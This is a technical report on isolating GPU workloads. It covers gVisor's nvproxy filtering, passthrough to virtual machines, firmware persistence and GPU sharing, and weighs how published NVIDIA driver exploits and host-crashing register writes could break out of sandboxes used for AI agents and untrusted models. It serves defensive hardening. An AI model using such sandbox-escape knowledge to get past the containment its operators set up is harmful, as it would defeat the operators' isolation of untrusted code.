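The lists are most useful for blocking access to driver code that CUDA programs don't need. gVisor's developers planned to build them by running representative programs and recording their calls, so obscure diagnostics and unusual object classes tend to stay off the lists until someone asks for them. If a hostile program sends an unlisted request, the driver never receives it. Blocking requests this way is safer than relying on the driver's permission flags, because the driver runs some of its own code before it checks those flags.

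But the lists can't stop an attack on a bug in how the driver handles a permitted command. Suppose CUDA needs a command whose structure contains a count, and the driver miscalculates a length when the count is very large. Because nvproxy has to allow the command, it would have to check the count to block the attack, and for many calls it doesn't check values. In the July 2024 source, the handler for a "simple" UVM call copies a structure of the expected size, forwards it and copies back the result.

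Bugs that depend on the order of calls are even harder to filter. An attack on a use-after-free might allocate an object, duplicate it and free it, which ordinary CUDA programs also do. nvproxy also cannot check GPU page faults or the commands that a program submits through the doorbell.

gVisor's developers considered stricter checks on values. They expected these to slow development, and they worried that adding restrictions after launch would break programs that people already ran. They also couldn't tell how many of NVIDIA's published flaws such checks would stop, because the bulletins gave too little detail. That problem remains.

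### 183 commands and two unchecked paths

gVisor recognized 183 control commands in April 2026, according to ibondarenko1's pull request 12921, a proposed change to its source. There doesn't seem to be a published total for the driver itself, so the share that nvproxy permits is unknown.

Operators can look up which commands nvproxy permits on their own system. gVisor's July 2025 package documentation describes a function, `SupportedIoctls`, that returns all four of nvproxy's lists for a given driver version. To count all the driver's commands, someone would have to extract them from NVIDIA's source for the same version, and that count would still leave out undocumented commands.

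The 183 commands are more than three times the 55 that gVisor's developers recorded in their minimal CUDA run. A general-purpose sandbox has to support many programs, so each one can reach driver code it never uses. An operator who runs a single fixed program could build a version of gVisor with shorter lists, but someone would have to update the lists whenever the program or the driver changed.

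Pull request 12921 addresses a gap in the lists through which nvproxy forwarded two undocumented groups of commands without checking their contents. ibondarenko1 contrasted this with gVisor's component for TPUs (Google's AI chips), which checks the parameters of every call.

The change would make nvproxy reject both groups, which could break programs that use version 525 of CUDA's libraries. It was still an open proposal on 11 April 2026, and it is unclear whether gVisor's developers have merged it since. Operators should assume that nvproxy still accepts both groups unless the source code of their gVisor version shows otherwise.

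Even if they were closed, nvproxy might not check everything else thoroughly. ibondarenko1 said the handlers validate the parameters of all 183 commands, which is probably an overstatement. Another proposal from the same month registers several new control commands as "simple", the label the UVM code uses for calls it copies without checking their values. gVisor's automated tests require a special handler when a structure contains a pointer, because a plain copy would pass the driver the wrong address.

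### If an attacker takes over the Sentry

gVisor has a second layer of defense. Linux restricts the Sentry itself, partly with a seccomp filter that allows only a short list of system calls. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* explains that an exploit against the Sentry is, by design, not enough to escape to the host.

This second layer is weaker when the sandbox has a GPU. The filter has to allow the ioctls that nvproxy forwards, and it can't read the command number or object class inside their structures. An attacker who controlled the Sentry could therefore ignore nvproxy's lists and send the driver any control command. The driver would still apply its own permission flags, but the attacker would have much the same access to the driver as a program in an ordinary container.

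The 2023 design document acknowledges this limit. The Sentry should be difficult to take over because it is written in Go and, according to gVisor's security model, the developers fuzz it continuously. But an attacker might not need to take it over if a permitted command already leads to a usable bug.

### What gVisor and Google promise

gVisor's developers have been fairly clear about these limits. The design document rules out extra isolation between GPU workloads as a goal, and Perot's announcement told users that the driver and hardware enforce isolation on the GPU, not gVisor. Liu and Ge (2023) discussed the same point on gVisor's mailing list. Ge asked whether gVisor stops a GPU program from making arbitrary direct memory accesses on machines without an IOMMU. Liu, a gVisor maintainer, replied that gVisor adds no hardware-level isolation beyond what NVIDIA's kernel driver configures.

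Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for a service that runs containers under gVisor, states that gVisor doesn't mitigate all NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities but still protects against vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Both claims are consistent with gVisor's design.

A sandbox above the driver still provides valuable protection against Linux bugs. One example, from gVisor's security model, is Dirty Cow, a well-known Linux flaw. An attacker exploited it by opening a particular file or making a particular debugging call, then using several threads to win a race and gain control of a page of system memory. gVisor's Sentry handles those calls with its own code, whether or not the sandbox has a GPU.

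How much the sandbox helps depends on the attacker. Someone with a working exploit for the NVIDIA driver doesn't need Linux's other bugs. But few exploits for this driver are public, and the author of a poisoned model may not have one. Perot's main example was a web interface for image generation that downloads models and extensions from other people's repositories. Malicious code in a model or extension would probably start by searching for files and passwords or trying a known Linux exploit, and gVisor protects well against both.

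gVisor's list of CVEs says little about the GPU path. The project normally assigns a CVE only if a flaw is specific to gVisor and wouldn't occur in another kind of sandbox. In one of its examples, an attacker changes gVisor's settings so that a sandbox uses the host's network code directly, then exploits a bug in that code. gVisor treats that as a Linux flaw. By the same reasoning, it probably wouldn't assign a CVE for a driver exploit that nvproxy forwards, because the exploit would also work in an ordinary container. A mistake in nvproxy itself, such as substituting the wrong host file, could qualify.

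gVisor's marketing is less careful. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* advertises GPU support as "bringing isolation to AI/ML workloads", although it also mentions that gVisor relays driver operations to the host's kernel drivers. A reader could easily miss that the relayed calls run in the kernel that the sandbox is supposed to protect.

### Would nvproxy have blocked the 2025 exploits?

gVisor's source gives some indication of how the two 2025 exploits would have fared. The following judgments are inferences from the version of 29 July 2024, because neither Quarkslab nor the X-Force researchers published a test under gVisor.

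| Step | Would nvproxy forward it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quarkslab: allocate memory that belongs to no GPU | Probably not | Ordinary CUDA programs are unlikely to need this class |
| Quarkslab: map that memory through the UVM module | Probably | CUDA maps its ordinary GPU memory through the same module |
| Quarkslab: open `/dev/nvidia0` after the crash | Yes | CUDA programs have to open this file |
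| X-Force: free one object from two threads | Probably | Programs have to be able to free objects |

Quarkslab tested its exploit on driver version 570.86.15, which is newer than this version of gVisor. nvproxy would have rejected that driver during setup, so the exploit would have had no GPU access. But the use-after-free also affected the older 535 series, so the same question arises for drivers that nvproxy accepted.

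For those drivers, the first step probably decides the outcome, because nvproxy checks the class of each object before it forwards an allocation. pkg.go.dev's *nvgpu* (2024), a copy of gVisor's definitions from two months later, lists five kinds of memory object among the lowest class numbers, and none has a name that suggests memory without a GPU. This is weak evidence, because the class for such memory could have a higher number. The way the developers built their lists is a better reason to expect nvproxy to refuse the allocation.

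If nvproxy blocked that class, the exploit would have stopped before the crash that made the second bug reachable. But this protection would have depended on the class being absent from nvproxy's list of allowed classes. If a popular program had needed the class, gVisor's developers would have had a good reason to add it, and nvproxy would then have forwarded the attack.

Bastide would also have had to rewrite the exploit for gVisor. The exploit found the kernel's location through the error code of an ordinary system call, which the Sentry would have answered instead of the host kernel. It also filled the freed stack with webcam buffers, which a sandbox wouldn't normally provide. The thread that died in the crash would have belonged to the Sentry, so the attacker might have frozen or stopped their own sandbox. A sandbox can therefore make a driver bug harder to exploit even when it doesn't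 block the bug. But a skilled attacker could look for other methods, including ones that use only the driver's own calls.

The X-Force exploit is harder to judge because NVIDIA hasn't said which object was involved. nvproxy keeps its own record of the objects in a sandbox, and in July 2024 one lock protected the whole record. If nvproxy held the lock while it forwarded each free, two threads in the same sandbox couldn't have freed an object at the same time, which might have prevented the race. By July 2025, gVisor's documentation listed a separate lock for each client, so frees from different clients could overlap.

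The lock might not have helped in either version. The driver also frees objects when a program closes a device file, and the flaw may have been in code that a different call reaches. Operators should therefore assume that nvproxy would have forwarded this attack.

### Ordinary containers and OpenShell

An ordinary container has nothing like nvproxy. According to Marczykowski-Górecki, NVIDIA has no special isolation for Docker, and using a GPU in a Docker container is equivalent to using it as an ordinary user on the host.

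OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents, adds stronger restrictions to the container but leaves the driver just as exposed. It runs the agent as an unprivileged user, limits which files it can access with a Linux feature called Landlock, and sends its network traffic through a proxy that enforces a policy. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime lets me give an AI agent GPU access* (2026) reports that seccomp system-call filters also stay active when the agent has a GPU. These controls help against an agent that tries to read private files or send data to an unknown server.

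NVIDIA calls OpenShell's GPU access "passthrough", but the driver stays in the host's kernel, unlike in passthrough to a virtual machine.

| What the program does | Ordinary container | OpenShell | gVisor with nvproxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an ordinary system call | Host's kernel handles it | Host's kernel handles it if the filter allows it | Sentry handles it |
| Sends a control command CUDA doesn't need | Driver receives it | Driver receives it | nvproxy usually refuses it |
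| Sends a control command CUDA needs | Driver receives it | Driver receives it | Driver receives nvproxy's copy |
| Submits work through the doorbell | GPU receives it | GPU receives it | GPU receives it |

The OpenShell entries for control commands are an inference. NVIDIA mentions no filter for individual GPU commands, and seccomp can't tell them apart.

NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enables GPU passthrough for an agent* (2026) argues that GPU access doesn't weaken OpenShell's security, because the option that adds a GPU doesn't change the security policy. The policy does stay the same, but the agent can now reach a large driver that the policy doesn't cover. In March 2026, NVIDIA went further and claimed that an agent with GPU access cannot escalate its privileges. That is true only if the driver has no bug that an ordinary user can exploit, and Quarkslab had published a complete exploit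 for such a bug five months earlier.

Some systems can filter GPU calls without a separate kernel like the Sentry. Android's *GPU syscall filtering* describes security rules that block deprecated or development-only GPU ioctls on production devices and limit profiling calls to the shell and debuggable apps. These rules filter by ioctl number. A similar filter on an NVIDIA system could distinguish the UVM module's operations but not the resource manager's control commands, which all share one number. To filter those commands, OpenShell would need a component that reads and copies their structures as nvproxy does, or NVIDIA would have to add a filter to the driver.

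### How operators can reduce the remaining risk

Operators can start by giving each job only the GPU features it needs, which NVIDIA groups into "driver capabilities" such as compute, graphics and video. A job that only runs CUDA, for example, doesn't need graphics or video. In an ordinary container, the setting mainly determines which of NVIDIA's libraries the program finds, and an attacker can call the driver without them. In gVisor, however, the July 2025 documentation shows that nvproxy also takes the enabled capabilities into account when it sets up its devices and builds the seccomp filter for the Sentry.

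Profiling needs particular caution because it requires unusual access to the hardware. *Adds device, ioctls, and new CapProfiling capability* (luiscape, 2026) would add gVisor support for NVIDIA's profiling tools, which measure how a program uses the GPU. One of the new commands carries a list of operations on the GPU's registers. luiscape put the commands behind a separate capability, partly because two containers on one GPU could use profiling data to spy on each other. Even an operator who allows "all" capabilities would have to add profiling by name. In late April 2026, a maintainer had largely approved the change, but it had failed an automated test because it referred to a structure that doesn't exist in NVIDIA's source.

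Jobs that don't use the GPU shouldn't have access to the driver. Edera, which sells an alternative, complains that NVIDIA's modules are loaded on every machine in a cluster, including those that never run GPU jobs. Whether that happens depends on how the operator sets up the cluster, but it is sound advice to load the modules only on machines that run GPU jobs, because a machine without them can't expose their bugs.

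Some risks arise before the sandbox starts. In Perot's demonstration, Docker installed the program's Python packages while building the container image, a step gVisor didn't cover, so a hostile package could have run code then. Perot also installed the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs on the host and had the two serious flaws that Wiz found. Operators should build untrusted images in an isolated environment and update the Toolkit as well as the driver.

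The strongest measure is to give each GPU tenant a separate machine. An attacker who takes over the kernel then finds no other tenant's data in memory. This costs more if small jobs leave GPUs idle, and it doesn't protect the operator, because the machine may hold passwords or have access to internal services. Operators should minimize the credentials on it and limit which systems it can contact. They should also erase and reinstall the machine between tenants, in case an attacker has left something behind.

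Google's GKE Sandbox offers both gVisor and small virtual machines with their own kernels, but the virtual machines don't support GPUs, so a customer who wants to sandbox GPU code there has to use gVisor. Google Cloud supports only CUDA workloads under gVisor and advises against GPU time-sharing between sandboxes. It also requires at least one group of machines without the sandbox, to keep system services away from untrusted code.

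However, a machine in Google's service is itself a virtual machine, and according to gVisor's design document, Google gives these machines their GPUs by passthrough. An attacker who escaped from gVisor through the NVIDIA driver would control that virtual machine's kernel, but would still have to get past Google's hypervisor to reach the physical server.

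## What changes when the driver runs inside the tenant's virtual machine?

When the NVIDIA driver runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, a bug in it no longer gives an attacker direct access to the host's kernel. But the tenant gets direct control of the physical card, including registers that ordinary programs could reach only through the driver. Researchers have crashed hosts from inside a guest this way. The operator must also ensure that one tenant leaves nothing harmful on the card for the next.

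### How a guest gets the GPU

Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* describes the host's side of passthrough. Kata Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside small virtual machines, documents what happens in the guest. Put together, the process looks like this:

1. The operator detaches the GPU from any driver on the host and binds it to `vfio-pci`, a generic driver that can hand a device over but can't operate a GPU.
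2. The virtual machine monitor, a host program that sets up the guest and emulates the rest of its hardware, opens the GPU through VFIO.
3. The monitor has the kernel enter the guest's memory in the IOMMU's tables, so that the GPU can reach those pages and no others.
4. The guest starts with the GPU attached, and its kernel loads NVIDIA's modules and creates the usual device files.
5. A CUDA program in the guest opens those files, and the guest's kernel handles its ioctls.

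VFIO assigns devices by IOMMU group, the smallest set of devices that the hardware can isolate from the rest of the machine. A graphics card and its audio output often share a group, so the operator has to detach both from the host's drivers before a guest can use either.

If a guest has 16 GB of memory, it uses addresses from 0 to 16 GB, wherever those pages are on the host, and the IOMMU translates each address the GPU uses. If a hostile guest programs the GPU to write at 20 GB, the IOMMU finds no entry and blocks the write. The Linux documentation describes direct memory access as by far the greatest risk in giving a guest control of a device, so the design depends heavily on this check. VFIO also has a mode without an IOMMU, which the documentation labels unsafe and which a provider should never use for untrusted code.

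### The 2025 exploits inside a guest

A guest running the same driver version would still have the two driver bugs Quarkslab reported, but an attacker who exploited them would become root only in that guest. The locks the dead thread left behind would hang only that guest's GPU work.

A customer who rents the whole virtual machine gains nothing by exploiting the driver, since the customer usually has root there already. An attacker who poisons a model that a company runs in its virtual machine would gain more. The attacker could read everything else in the guest, such as passwords and other models, and write to the GPU's registers directly.

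Driver updates are still useful inside the guest. Marczykowski-Górecki recommended that Golem run a trusted, regularly updated kernel and driver in the virtual machine and isolate the workload further within it. An attacker then has to exploit the driver before reaching the hardware, although a tenant with root can skip that step.

### What the tenant can reach instead

| Component | Where it runs | What a tenant who controls the guest's kernel can do |
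|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor, such as KVM | Host's kernel | Make it handle unusual instructions and memory mappings |
| Virtual machine monitor, such as QEMU | User space on the host | Send strange requests to the devices it emulates |
| VFIO | Host's kernel | Read and write the GPU's PCI settings through it |
| GPU registers | GPU | Read and write many of them directly |
| GSP and other firmware | GPU | Send messages that NVIDIA's driver would never send |

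Any of these could have bugs. In August 2026, for example, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* announced a flaw in the memory-management code of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux.

The GSP is more exposed in this setup. It accepts messages only from the kernel driver, but the tenant now controls that driver and can remove its permission checks, so the GSP's firmware would have to reject any dangerous message itself. But this GSP serves only the tenant's own GPU, so taking it over doesn't immediately expose anyone else's work.

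Passthrough can also expose hypervisor bugs that guests without a device can't reach. Xen Project's *PCI passthrough code reading back hardware registers* (2020) describes one in the Xen hypervisor. Xen's interrupt code trusted values it read back from a device. A guest could change those values through an undocumented function of the device and crash the host, and Xen's developers couldn't rule out that the guest might gain control of the host. In a later advisory, Xen Project reported that a guest could crash the host if its assigned device used I/O ports, an older way for the CPU to communicate with hardware.

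### Why direct control exposes more of the card

When the driver runs on the host, a program asks it for a block of memory or a command queue, and the driver decides which registers to write. With passthrough, the guest can write to the registers itself. Many of them are in BAR0, a range of addresses through which the CPU controls the card.

According to Golem's notes, a hostile guest with this access could write to bus control registers in BAR0 and make the GPU stop answering requests over PCI Express, the bus that connects it to the machine. This was easy on every GPU tested, from the Pascal, Turing, Ampere and Ada generations. One host's kernel locked up, and another host froze immediately.

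Bethwaite (2018), in *outstanding issues with GPU passthrough*, warned other cloud operators that a malicious guest might restart the host or ruin the card through registers that control power and bus resets. QEMU can intercept access to these registers, but its developers have to know which ones to block. According to Bethwaite, NVIDIA gave some partners guidance on this but largely resisted requests to publish it.

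NVIDIA may since have closed some of these paths. NVIDIA's *Releases* for its GPU administration tools mentions a "BAR firewall" on Blackwell cards, which suggests the hardware now restricts some access through these windows. Golem's tests did not include Blackwell.

### Crashing the host through PCI settings

Every PCI Express device also has a configuration space, up to 4,096 bytes of registers that hold its settings. VFIO intercepts the guest's access to this space. According to a comment in *VFIO PCI config space virtualization* (Williamson, 2012), the code is meant to give the guest's driver flexibility, but the driver can't be trusted with every field. VFIO therefore hides some registers, emulates others, and passes the rest through to the device.

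In *VFIO*, Rajapaksha, Koteshwara and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement by writing random values at random positions. They found ten failures across four kinds of device. Three involved GPUs, and all three crashed the host, one after a single write. The GPU failures came from positions that belong to no documented feature. Franke (2025), who presented the work, explained that device makers use such positions for their own hidden registers.

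The results don't include the GPU's manufacturer, so they may not apply to NVIDIA's cards. The crashes also required access to a whole physical device. The team had not yet seen them with virtual functions, the separate slices that some devices can present to different guests.

In April 2025, Rajapaksha, in *[RFC PATCH 0/2] vfio/pci*, proposed that VFIO block access to the undocumented positions. Two Linux developers were doubtful. Alex Williamson replied that VFIO depends on hardware to contain errors, because intercepting every access would make passthrough too slow to be worthwhile. He also asked whether a guest could cause the same failures through a device's other registers. Rajapaksha hadn't tested that, but Golem's experiment suggests a guest could do so on NVIDIA GPUs, since the writes that froze Golem's host went through BAR0.

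Jason Gunthorpe, the other developer, thought QEMU was a better place for the filter. Gunthorpe also considered some servers unsuitable for virtualization because their firmware turns a PCI Express bus error into a fatal error for the whole machine. A provider should therefore test each combination of server and GPU before renting it out. Rajapaksha and colleagues also suggested giving guests an older virtual chipset that hides the upper part of the configuration space. This would have blocked all three GPU crashes but would do nothing about BAR0.

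None of these experiments gave a guest access to the host's memory. A crash is still serious if eight tenants share a server with one GPU each, because one of them can stop the work of the other seven.

### How far can an operator trust the card?

Marczykowski-Górecki concluded that nobody could audit passthrough effectively in a reasonable time, because NVIDIA encrypts the firmware and doesn't document the relevant hardware. Google had the same problem when it first offered cloud GPUs. In a 2017 post quoted in Firmware Security's *Google on fuzzing PCIe*, a Google engineer wrote that the company couldn't examine the code for a GPU's main processors. It concentrated on keeping a compromised card from harming the rest of the machine.

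That containment depends mostly on the IOMMU. Zhu (2017) showed that, without it, malicious code on a small processor inside an NVIDIA GPU could read and write the CPU's memory while still doing the processor's normal job. Zhu also described ways around the IOMMU. Bethwaite pointed to another possible weakness, a PCI Express feature called Address Translation Services, which lets a device keep its own copies of the IOMMU's translations. A compromised device might use the feature to reach memory it shouldn't, and Bethwaite reported that the largest cloud providers had gone to some effort to disable it.

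Xen's developers have warned about undocumented device functions since at least *Non-standard PCI device functionality may render pass-through insecure* (2015). In their support statement, they describe passthrough as "generally not safe" for completely untrusted guests, but they also say it has a significant security benefit when it removes drivers from the host. Both can be true because giving a hostile guest a physical device is riskier than giving it none, but if the guest needs a GPU anyway, the alternative may be to run NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel. Marczykowski-Górecki similarly found no security guarantee in either Docker or passthrough, and recommended passthrough as one layer of defense.

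According to Golem's notes from October 2024, NVIDIA officially supported passthrough only on selected data-center cards, with a supported hypervisor and an additional license. A provider that rents out gaming cards may therefore wait a long time for a fix, and a hardware flaw might have no fix.

### What the next tenant inherits

When a tenant leaves, the host normally resets the GPU before giving it to someone else. A function-level reset restarts one device without restarting the server. In confidential computing mode, it "resets and scrubs the GPU", including its memory and registers, according to NVIDIA.

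An operator who uses ordinary passthrough shouldn't assume the same result without testing. One test is to fill the GPU's memory with a known pattern in one guest, shut that guest down, and search for the pattern from another. If any of it remains, the reset is inadequate. Finding none is weaker evidence that the reset works, because the GPU also has smaller memories that the test may not reach.

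Resets can also fail. CloudRift, a GPU cloud company, published a kernel log in which the host tried to reset a GPU that had an unfinished transaction. Tom's Hardware reported that the problem affected the RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000, both Blackwell cards, after a virtual machine shut down. Some hosts locked up completely. Users had not reported the problem on older cards such as the RTX 4090.

A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Nvidia-smi No devices were found Cannot initialize GSP firmware RM*, describes a related failure. If a Windows guest shut down normally, a Linux guest could use the GPU next. After a guest crashed, the GSP seemed to keep some of its old state, and the next guest couldn't start the GPU until the host rebooted. This is one user's diagnosis, and the post doesn't report a data leak. It suggests that some state can remain after a tenant fails to shut down cleanly, which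 a hostile tenant might do deliberately.

A tenant who changes the VBIOS, the startup firmware stored on the card, is a more serious danger. A reset restarts the card from this firmware, so it wouldn't remove a malicious version. Marczykowski-Górecki warned that such a version could attack the host or other guests through direct memory access, which would completely break isolation.

NVIDIA uses signed firmware to prevent this. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a particular file, and a GPU can check it without knowing the key. The GPU's boot ROM, a program that can't be changed, verifies trusted firmware this way. The Linux kernel documentation page *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes the next stage on GPUs up to the Ampere generation, in which a program stored with the VBIOS checks the firmware for the GSP and other small processors after each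 reset. Only trusted firmware can access the most sensitive registers. According to Golem's notes, this restriction has protected the VBIOS and the overheating safeguards since the Maxwell generation.

A valid signature proves that NVIDIA approved the firmware, but the firmware may still contain bugs. Marczykowski-Górecki noted that researchers had already broken slightly older versions of this protection. An attacker might also try to install an old signed version with a known flaw. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists one limit on such downgrades. Once a server with Hopper GPUs runs version 1.8.0 or later of its firmware package, NVIDIA doesn't support going back to 1.7.1 or earlier.

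Obenour's *Protecting against Persistently Compromised PCI Devices* describes how an attacker could use a card with modified firmware. The card behaves normally until the host restarts, then attacks during startup, when the host's firmware turns the IOMMU off for compatibility. Obenour concluded that GPU passthrough isn't secure, which is too strong for a provider whose cards reject modified firmware, because the attacker would first have to bypass the signature check. But the attack would defeat the common precaution of erasing and reinstalling a server between tenants, since the server has to restart with the card in place.

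Some GPU settings are designed to survive a reset. The H100, a Hopper GPU, stores its confidential computing mode in permanent memory so that the mode stays the same for the next guest. Operators should therefore check a card's settings as well as its firmware version before they reassign it.

### Servers with several GPUs

AI servers often contain eight GPUs that exchange data directly. They may do this over PCI Express or NVLink, NVIDIA's faster connection, which large servers route through chips called NVSwitches. If different tenants use GPUs in the same server, the operator has to control these links as well as access to main memory.

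The IOMMU can check only traffic that passes through it, and a PCI Express switch may send data directly from one GPU to another. Access Control Services, a feature of many switches, can force that traffic through the IOMMU, and NVIDIA requires it for its Kata setup. Without Access Control Services, Linux may put several GPUs in one IOMMU group, and the operator must then assign the whole group to a single guest. Bethwaite warned in 2018 that on a server with the wrong switches, an operator might not be able to isolate the GPUs properly.

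NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* requires that all the GPUs in a server go to one virtual machine, so the links between them connect only GPUs that belong to the same tenant. Kata's example for a large server passes eight GPUs and four NVSwitches together. A customer who needs one GPU therefore has to rent all eight or use a smaller server. NVIDIA doesn't support vGPU in this setup.

### Docker Sandboxes, Kata and Fly.io

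Docker publishes copies of `nvidia.ko` and `nvidia-uvm.ko` built for the kernel that its sandboxes run. A script bundles them with NVIDIA's libraries and firmware, and the user installs the bundle on the host, where the sandbox can find it. The modules run only in the guest. Nothing else on the machine can be using the GPU, so a workstation whose only GPU drives the display doesn't qualify.

The modules have to match the guest's kernel, and users have to rebuild the bundle after each upgrade of Docker Sandboxes. A fix for the NVIDIA driver therefore probably reaches a sandbox only after Docker releases new modules and the user rebuilds the bundle. A delay is less dangerous than for a driver on the host, but it leaves the sandbox's contents exposed for longer.

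Kata is aimed at clusters managed with Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs and manages GPU software in these clusters, binds the GPUs to VFIO and offers them to virtual machines. NVIDIA's instructions require administrators to remove its GPU drivers from the host because they interfere with this step. Administrators can confirm the drivers are not loaded by running `lsmod | grep nvidia`, which should print nothing.

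Inside the virtual machine, Kata starts an ordinary container and gives it the GPU's device files. Kata builds the guest's file system from a short list of components and leaves out most of a normal Linux distribution, so an attacker finds fewer tools.

Fly.io, a cloud company that already ran customers' containers in virtual machines, found passthrough expensive to secure. *We Were Wrong About GPUs*, its account of the project, calls a GPU "just about the worst case hardware peripheral". The company put its GPUs in separate servers, away from customers who didn't need them, and paid two outside firms for security assessments. These servers were idle more often than its others. Braun (2025), in *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io*, reports that the company also found NVIDIA's existing GPU virtualization technology unsuitable.

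Fly.io's precautions suit the known risks well. If a guest crashes the host through its GPU, only other GPU customers lose their work, and a compromised card can attack fewer neighbors.

### What confidential computing adds

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode mainly protects a tenant from the host, specifically from a dishonest operator or an attacker who has taken over the hypervisor. In ordinary passthrough, either could read the guest's memory or intercept its data on the way to the GPU.

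The mode works with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU protects from the host. This protection requires AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The guest and the GPU agree on secret keys when the driver starts. According to NVIDIA, they then exchange encrypted data through a bounce buffer, an area of memory outside the protected region. The host can access this buffer but can't decrypt its contents.

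Before sending any data, the tenant can request a signed report from the GPU on its condition, a process called attestation. In one example from NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata*, a program verifies the report's signature and compares measurements of the driver and VBIOS with NVIDIA's reference values. This check can expose modified firmware left by an earlier tenant if the part of the GPU that produces the report has not been compromised.

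On servers with several GPUs, the links between the GPUs also need protection. On Hopper, Kata uses protected PCIe mode, which reserves all the NVSwitches for one confidential virtual machine. Blackwell GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic, so the tenant doesn't have to trust the switches.

Outsiders can't easily verify how well the design works. Gu (2026) listed the lack of public specifications as one of three main obstacles to assessing it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) includes security findings reported to NVIDIA.

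Confidential computing would help if another tenant escaped from a virtual machine and took over the host, because the attacker still couldn't read the protected guest's memory. It doesn't stop a hostile guest from crashing the host. It also doesn't protect a tenant from a poisoned model running in the tenant's own virtual machine. If the model's code exploits the NVIDIA driver there, it can read the guest's data after decryption.

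## Does sharing one GPU among tenants bring the host's driver back?

It usually does. When containers share a GPU, NVIDIA's driver runs in the host's kernel, even if the operator divides the chip into hardware partitions. With NVIDIA's vGPU software, virtual machines share a GPU and each runs its own driver, but NVIDIA code on the host still has to handle the guests' requests. NVIDIA has repeatedly announced flaws in that code that a malicious guest could exploit.

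### Why operators share GPUs

Suppose a customer runs a small model that needs 8 GB of an 80 GB GPU and keeps the GPU busy a tenth of the time. With whole-GPU passthrough, nobody else can use the other 72 GB or the idle time. *MaLV-OS* (2025), a proposal for a machine-learning operating system for clouds, calls this lack of sharing the main limitation of passthrough. An operator that fits seven such customers on one GPU needs a seventh as many GPUs as it would with passthrough.

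Operators have three main ways to do this:

| Method | Which kernel runs the driver | What separates the tenants' GPU memory | What a driver exploit reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing among containers | Host's kernel | Page tables that the host's driver fills in | Host's kernel, and so every tenant on the machine |
| Hardware partitions (MIG) among containers | Host's kernel | Separate sections of memory, which the host's driver sets up | Host's kernel, and so every tenant on the machine |
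| vGPU among virtual machines | Each guest's kernel, with more NVIDIA code on the host | A fixed share of memory for each guest, which the host's software assigns | The attacker's own guest, unless the host's NVIDIA code also has a usable flaw |

### Time-sharing among containers

In time-sharing, the GPU runs one program briefly, saves its state and switches to the next. The operator gives every container the same device files, so all tenants' ioctls go to one copy of `nvidia.ko`. Each program has its own page tables, which keep it out of the others' memory. But by default no memory is reserved for any tenant, so one program can use it all and make the others fail.

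An attacker who takes over the host's kernel controls the driver that fills in those page tables, so the separation between tenants on the GPU offers no protection.

Google Cloud tells customers not to use time-sharing for sandboxed Pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together, because the GPU "isn't fully isolated between Pods". This is good advice, but tenants with separate GPUs can still share a driver. If an operator gives each of two gVisor sandboxes on one machine its own GPU, the tenants no longer share GPU memory, but nvproxy still forwards both tenants' calls to the same driver in the host's kernel. A bug in that driver could expose them both.

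Google also offers virtual machines with a fraction of an RTX PRO 6000 GPU, but it doesn't support them in GKE Sandbox and doesn't say why. Compatibility may be the reason, because nvproxy works only with driver versions that gVisor's developers have added support for.

### MIG among containers

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is a feature of some NVIDIA data-center and workstation GPUs that divides a chip into as many as seven instances. Each instance has its own processing units and portions of memory and cache. An 80 GB H100, for example, can hold seven instances with about 10 GB each. The instances run at the same time, and a tenant in one can't use up another's memory.

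Researchers have found gaps in this separation. Gu and colleagues' list of known security flaws in NVIDIA GPUs includes MIG isolation problems described in a 2023 paper, for which researchers reverse-engineered the GPU's TLBs (caches of recent address translations). *PAGE404* (2026), a paper about breaking GPU isolation, cites a 2026 side-channel attack on MIG's cache partitions. In a side-channel attack, the attacker learns about another tenant indirectly, often by measuring how long an operation takes. This can leak information, but it doesn't give the attacker control of the driver or the kernel.

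MIG does little to protect the driver from attacks. A container with a MIG instance still opens `/dev/nvidiactl` and `/dev/nvidia-uvm`. Additional device files determine which instance a container may use, but the same kernel modules handle requests from all seven tenants.

Quarkslab's use-after-free, for instance, was in records the driver keeps in the host's main memory. MIG divides only the GPU, so it probably wouldn't have prevented the exploit. An attacker who gained control of the host's kernel that way could reach the other six tenants' data and reconfigure the partitions.

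### How vGPU works

To use vGPU, an operator installs the Virtual GPU Manager alongside the hypervisor. The Manager creates several virtual GPUs on one card and gives each a fixed amount of memory. The hypervisor attaches one to each guest. It appears to the guest as an ordinary NVIDIA GPU, and the guest loads NVIDIA's driver for it.

A PyTorch program in the guest might then allocate memory and start a calculation like this:

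1. `libcuda.so` issues ioctls, and the driver in the guest's kernel receives them.
2. The guest's driver checks permissions and keeps track of the program's objects.
3. For some management tasks, the guest's driver sends a request to the Virtual GPU Manager on the host.
4. The Manager checks that the request stays within the guest's share of the GPU, carries it out and replies.
5. The program submits its calculation through the doorbell, and the GPU receives it without the Manager's help.

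This division keeps vGPU fast because programs submit work often and need management tasks much less often. It also keeps most of a program's ioctls away from the host. But a tenant with root in the guest can replace the guest's driver and send requests to the Manager that NVIDIA's own driver would never make. If the Manager mishandles one of these requests, the damage happens on the host.

Recent data-center GPUs support vGPU with SR-IOV, a standard that lets one card appear as several devices. *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2024) explains that the card has physical functions, which represent the device itself, and virtual functions, which the hypervisor can assign to different guests. The paper says this arrangement improves security. The claim is reasonable for direct memory access, because the IOMMU can confine each virtual function to its own guest's memory.

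A guest with a virtual function should also have less control of the card than one with the whole GPU. But the host keeps the physical function and still needs NVIDIA's software to manage it.

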